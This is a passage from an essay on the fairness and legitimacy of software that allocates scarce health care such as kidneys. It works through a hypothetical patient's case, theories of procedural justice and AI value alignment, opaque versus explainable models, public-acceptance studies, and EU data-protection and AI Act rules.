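- *Revision and appeals*: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise its policy when new evidence or arguments appear.
- *Regulation*: voluntary or public oversight enforces the other three.

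Suppose Farah, who is 58, needs a kidney. Her hospital's software gives her a 71 per cent chance of surviving for five years after a transplant. The cut-off for joining the waiting list is 75 per cent, so the software refuses her, and she gets a letter with the words "not suitable at present". No doctor has looked at the decision.

| Condition | What the hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish the cut-off, the facts that the software uses and the reasons for choosing them |
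| Relevance | Explain why survival matters when kidneys are scarce, and why the software counts missed appointments |
| Revision and appeals | Let Farah correct her record and argue for a lower cut-off |
| Regulation | Answer to an outside body that can order it to reconsider |

The bare letter fails the first condition, which makes the others hard to use. Once the hospital publishes its criteria, Farah learns that missed appointments lowered her score. The hospital's reason is at least relevant, since patients who miss appointments may also miss the drugs that protect a new kidney. But the clinic itself cancelled two of the four appointments recorded as missed. When the record is corrected, her predicted chance rises to 76 per cent and she joins the list. Patients in the British liver scheme have asked for an appeals process, and the need to correct errors like this is the simplest argument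 for one.

If the record had been right, Farah would still have had 71 per cent, and the hospital could not have used the four conditions to determine whether 75 was the right cut-off. Heinrichs reports Alex Friedman's criticism that reasonable people disagree about which considerations to include, with age as the obvious example. Even if they agreed on the list, they could disagree just as stubbornly about the weights. They also disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. One person may think it monstrous to leave the sanctity of life out of the discussion, while another thinks nobody can be expected to accept it as a reason. *The ethical canary* adds that people can disagree about what makes a procedure fair, so moving from principles to procedures doesn't end the dispute.

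Badano thinks the relevance condition admits too many considerations, because almost anything is relevant to getting value for money from health care. NICE has considered severity, innovation, care at the end of life, disadvantaged groups and children alongside cost-effectiveness, and decision-makers have to balance a long list like this by intuition. The condition also allows a large loss to one person for the sake of small gains to many. Under Badano's stricter test, a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reject it, provided that everyone is looking for principles that others could not reject either. This standard is hard to meet when every possible rule leaves somebody without a kidney. The person passed over can't reject a rule merely because she loses under it, but the test still needs a way to compare her complaint with those that another rule would produce.

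### When a fair process gives an unjust result

A hospital could meet all four conditions and still treat people unjustly. *Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice* summarises several relations that John Rawls distinguished between procedures and results. In *pure* procedural justice, no standard of a just result exists apart from the procedure. A fair lottery between people with equal claims is a plausible example. In *imperfect* procedural justice, there is such a standard, and the procedure gives the best chance of meeting it but no guarantee. For example, a criminal trial aims to convict the guilty, but even a properly run trial can convict an innocent person.

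As Badano reads him, Daniels relies on pure procedural justice, on which an allocation is just because a fair process produced it. This is hard to believe when an allocation unintentionally leaves one group worse off. Heinrichs gives an example from American kidney transplantation. One policy aimed to get the most quality-adjusted life years from each kidney, which favoured close tissue matches. Most donors were white, and tissue types differ between populations, so people of colour received fewer transplants although the rule did not mention race. A reformed policy gave matching less weight, which helped people of colour but reduced the total health benefit.

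Farah's hospital might have the same problem. Its software doesn't use patients' addresses, but it counts missed appointments, and people in villages two bus rides away miss more of them. Suppose 12 per cent of candidates from the city and 30 per cent from the villages fall below the cut-off. This could happen even if everyone who agreed to count missed appointments was fair-minded, because they may not have thought about the buses.

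A defender of Daniels and Sabin can reply that no procedure guarantees justice, and that theirs at least provides for revision. This is convincing if the process is the imperfect kind, where a bad result is a reason to change the rule, but the defender must then give up the claim that a fair process makes the result just. The process can still make a decision *legitimate*, meaning that the hospital has the right to act on it for now, even if it later proves unjust. Nunes and Rego (2013) raise the same distinction in *Priority Setting in Health Care* when they ask whether the approach is fair as well as legitimate. Legitimacy may not comfort Farah, who could die before the next review, so appeals have to be quick.

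Heinrichs proposes adding measurement to the relevance condition. Before adopting a criterion, an institution should calculate how it would affect different groups and publish the results in plain language. Algorithms are useful for this because testing them can expose and measure existing inequalities. Heinrichs describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. At the same level of past costs, people of colour were significantly sicker than white people, so the software was a poor guide to who needed care. Replacing costs with a measure of health brought many more people of colour into the programme.

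Measurement doesn't determine which differences are unjust, and someone has to choose which groups and harms to measure. Heinrichs accepts both limits and thinks the people affected should help design the measurements.

Some people would judge an allocation only by its procedure. *Justifiability and AI* considers a queue ordered entirely by coin flips, which someone could defend whatever its racial make-up. The paper takes no general position on whether procedure or outcome matters more. It suggests that random choice might be justifiable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances. Defenders of lotteries would disagree about organs.

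### Endorsement, public reason and dissent

Gabriel's wider subject is alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. He calls the problem "political not metaphysical" because the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair. He considers three ways to find such principles.

The first approach is to find an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and others because they believe rights promote welfare. Gabriel warns that such agreement can be superficial. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on principles such as fairness but differed on what those principles required.

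A second route is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. The third is social choice, meaning either adding up people's preferences or voting after public discussion. He sees a particular advantage in democratic procedures because they can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, as well as that it is justified. This makes the principle binding in a way it otherwise would not be.

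In allocation, human rights rule out refusing someone treatment because of her religion, but they don't rank Bilal above Agnes. The veil of ignorance makes people impartial, but impartial people can still disagree about how much extra priority the worst off should have. Voting can put a number on that priority, but Gabriel recognises that it then runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem, and that the public can endorse something terrible, as it often has.

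Binns considers a bank whose software turns down a loan. The customer asks why, and the bank defends its method. If they still disagree, someone has to decide whose standards count. Using the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while using the customer's would let anyone veto a careful and accurate system. Binns's answer is *public reason*, under which the bank has to justify its system by principles that all reasonable people could accept, without relying on a contested doctrine.

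The same limit applies to the customer. Suppose that landlords used to favour members of one religion, and a new scoring system removes the bias. A member who now finds it harder to rent a flat can't demand the old advantage back, because religion is not a publicly acceptable reason for it. Binns leaves citizens to work out the exact content of the shared principles. Those principles would easily exclude churchgoing from a kidney score, but they might allow a *w* of either 0.7 or 1.2.

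Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident that anyone can settle the principles first. They take up Ruth Chang's idea, developed for a single decision-maker, that the options in a hard choice can be on a par. They argue that when many people have a stake, a hard choice becomes political, and a designer can't resolve it by collecting more data about preferences. They say developers should commit publicly to whom a system serves and how it will be judged, and give those people ways to object, rather than choose on their behalf. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as useful evidence that the current specification needs changing.

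An earlier version of the paper (2020) calls for channels for dissent before, during and after a value commitment, and gives developers and those who govern the system a duty to mediate between stakeholders. Its example is Amazon's face-recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used the software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour. Amazon replied that the group had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a use. But raising a threshold generally reduces false matches and misses more true ones, so someone has to decide which mistake is worse.

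The three approaches give different answers if Farah accepts her 71 per cent but objects to the cut-off. In Gabriel's democratic approach, the main question is whether the public endorsed the principle behind the cut-off through a fair process. If so, the cut-off can bind her even though she voted against it. Even after such a vote, Binns would require the hospital to give Farah reasons that she could reasonably accept, and would hold her objection to the same standard. Dobbe and colleagues would want her complaint to reach someone who can change the cut-off, even if she can't yet express it as a principle that everyone shares.

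Their approach is therefore better at detecting harms that the official criteria missed, like the bus journeys, but worse at ending an argument. Well-organised groups can object more loudly than isolated patients, and the software needs a cut-off today. Binns's test would filter out some bad objections, and a vote could set the cut-off until the next review. The approaches can be combined, but only if the hospital gives dissenters a real chance of changing the cut-off.

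### Accurate systems that nobody can explain

This becomes harder if the hospital can't explain its own software. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy should usually matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and plausible theories have often misled doctors. In his view, patients need careful testing to show that a system works for a defined task.

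In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon found a clash between accuracy and transparency in 16 of the 115 papers they reviewed, more than any other value conflict. The usual explanation is that people can follow only fairly simple models, and that simplifying a model can make it less accurate. Some contributors, including one who called the human body "a black box," shared London's view that medicine has always tolerated mystery.

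Suppose that replacing a points formula with an opaque model would help 40 more of every 1,000 transplant recipients survive for five years. Those 40 people have a very strong claim. But the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, because a patient who takes aspirin runs the risk for her own benefit, whereas a patient who loses her place in a queue loses it for someone else's. Critics argue that she is therefore owed a reason, and that unexplained allocation is procedurally unfair even when it saves more lives. Without an explanation, she can't tell whether the system used a wrong fact, so she can't appeal. Binns suggests that if the only explanation is that a neural network produced the result, the justification may fail by default.

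Separating the forecast from the rule that uses it narrows the dispute. A committee could announce that kidneys go to whoever would gain the most years of life, and use an opaque model only to estimate those years. The public could then debate the rule, and later deaths would show how accurate the estimates were. Binns likewise thinks that a system's goals can matter more than how it reaches each output.

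Outsiders can also test a model without understanding how it works internally. The comparison that exposed the cancer anomaly in the British liver score would have worked on a neural network too. For an individual, software can look for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, such as attending two more appointments. Heinrichs describes a fairness measure based on this idea that compares how much effort people in different groups would need to reverse a decision. Searching for the smallest change doesn't give everyone something to do, because people can't change some traits, such as their age.

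London's argument is much weaker if the model also chooses the weights. A hospital can check a forecast against whether the patient survives, but no later event shows whether *w* should have been 0.7 or 1.2. The hospital therefore can't justify an unexplained value judgement by its accuracy.

### Designing around the conflict

Sometimes a designer can avoid choosing between two values. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon describe two ways.

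One way to resolve a value conflict is to ask what each value is for. If a hospital wants an explainable model only so that someone can be held responsible for mistakes, it could use a more accurate opaque model, record every decision and name a doctor responsible for each one. This solution fails when people also want the explanation for its own sake, because being told why is part of being treated with respect.

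The other is *value flexibility*, which means letting a system adapt to different users. A navigation aid for people with dementia could have one setting that guides them step by step and another that leaves them freer to wander. Transplant software could let each patient decide in advance whether to accept a kidney from an older donor in return for a shorter wait.

Flexibility works best when people want different things for themselves. It helps less when one person wants two things that the technology can't provide together, such as full freedom and full safety. It also fails when two people want the same kidney or ventilator. Even if every setting the software offers Bilal and Agnes fits their values, only one of them can have it. This conflict disappears only if the supply grows, as it did for dialysis in Seattle.

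### What people accept

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies. In the first six, people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought that machines could neither fully think nor feel. They objected even when the decision turned out well. The other three tested ways to reduce the aversion, such as having the machine only give advice. Some helped, but none reliably removed it.

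People seem more relaxed about using AI to allocate livers. In *Should AI Allocate Livers for Transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 members of the British public online. Of these, 69.2 per cent considered the use of AI acceptable, and 72.7 per cent said it would not make them less likely to donate their organs. Respondents valued accuracy, consistency and impartiality in a decision-maker more than empathy or being able to understand the decision. The citizens' jurors who strongly preferred the accurate kidney system had similar priorities. The researchers described the liver survey as a pilot, and its sample was not representative.

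In a 2025 study, Dillion, Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to ethical dilemmas with those of "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. Also in 2025, Myers and Everett reported four studies with about 2,600 people, who trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave the same moral advice. Participants also distrusted advisers who recommended sacrificing some people for a greater total benefit, a trade-off that many allocation rules make.

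These results are less contradictory than they look. Rating advice is different from handing over a decision, and liver allocation already sounds to many people like a technical matter. The wording of a question may therefore strongly affect the answers. A respondent who approves of "AI in liver allocation" may imagine software that predicts survival, not software that decides how much survival should count.

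Acceptance is also different from legitimacy. If 69 per cent of people are happy with a system, that doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it on the other 31 per cent, and answering an online survey is not the kind of endorsement Gabriel means. A properly authorised rule can also be unpopular without losing its authority. Acceptance still matters in practice, because if even a few per cent of donors withdrew out of distrust of the software, patients would die, however good its ranking was.

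### What the law requires in 2026

European Union law deals with these questions mainly through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an institution relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data are more tightly restricted and require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

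A decision may fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a transplant score that surgeons almost always follow. In 2025 the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. An institution in the EU that sent Farah's one-line letter would probably have to give a much fuller explanation.

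The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software for triaging emergency patients and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. The Act does not name organ allocation, though some allocation systems would probably fall into the second category. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and design for human oversight. Public bodies that use the listed systems generally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

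These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Either date could apply to emergency triage software, depending on how regulators classify it. Until then, patients have to rely mostly on data protection, medical and anti-discrimination law.

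The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A committee's points formula may therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, although Article 22 can still apply to it. Neither law determines how much weight a patient's age should have relative to her chance of survival. A hospital could keep perfect records and have a doctor review every refusal, but still use a model to set that weight, *w*.
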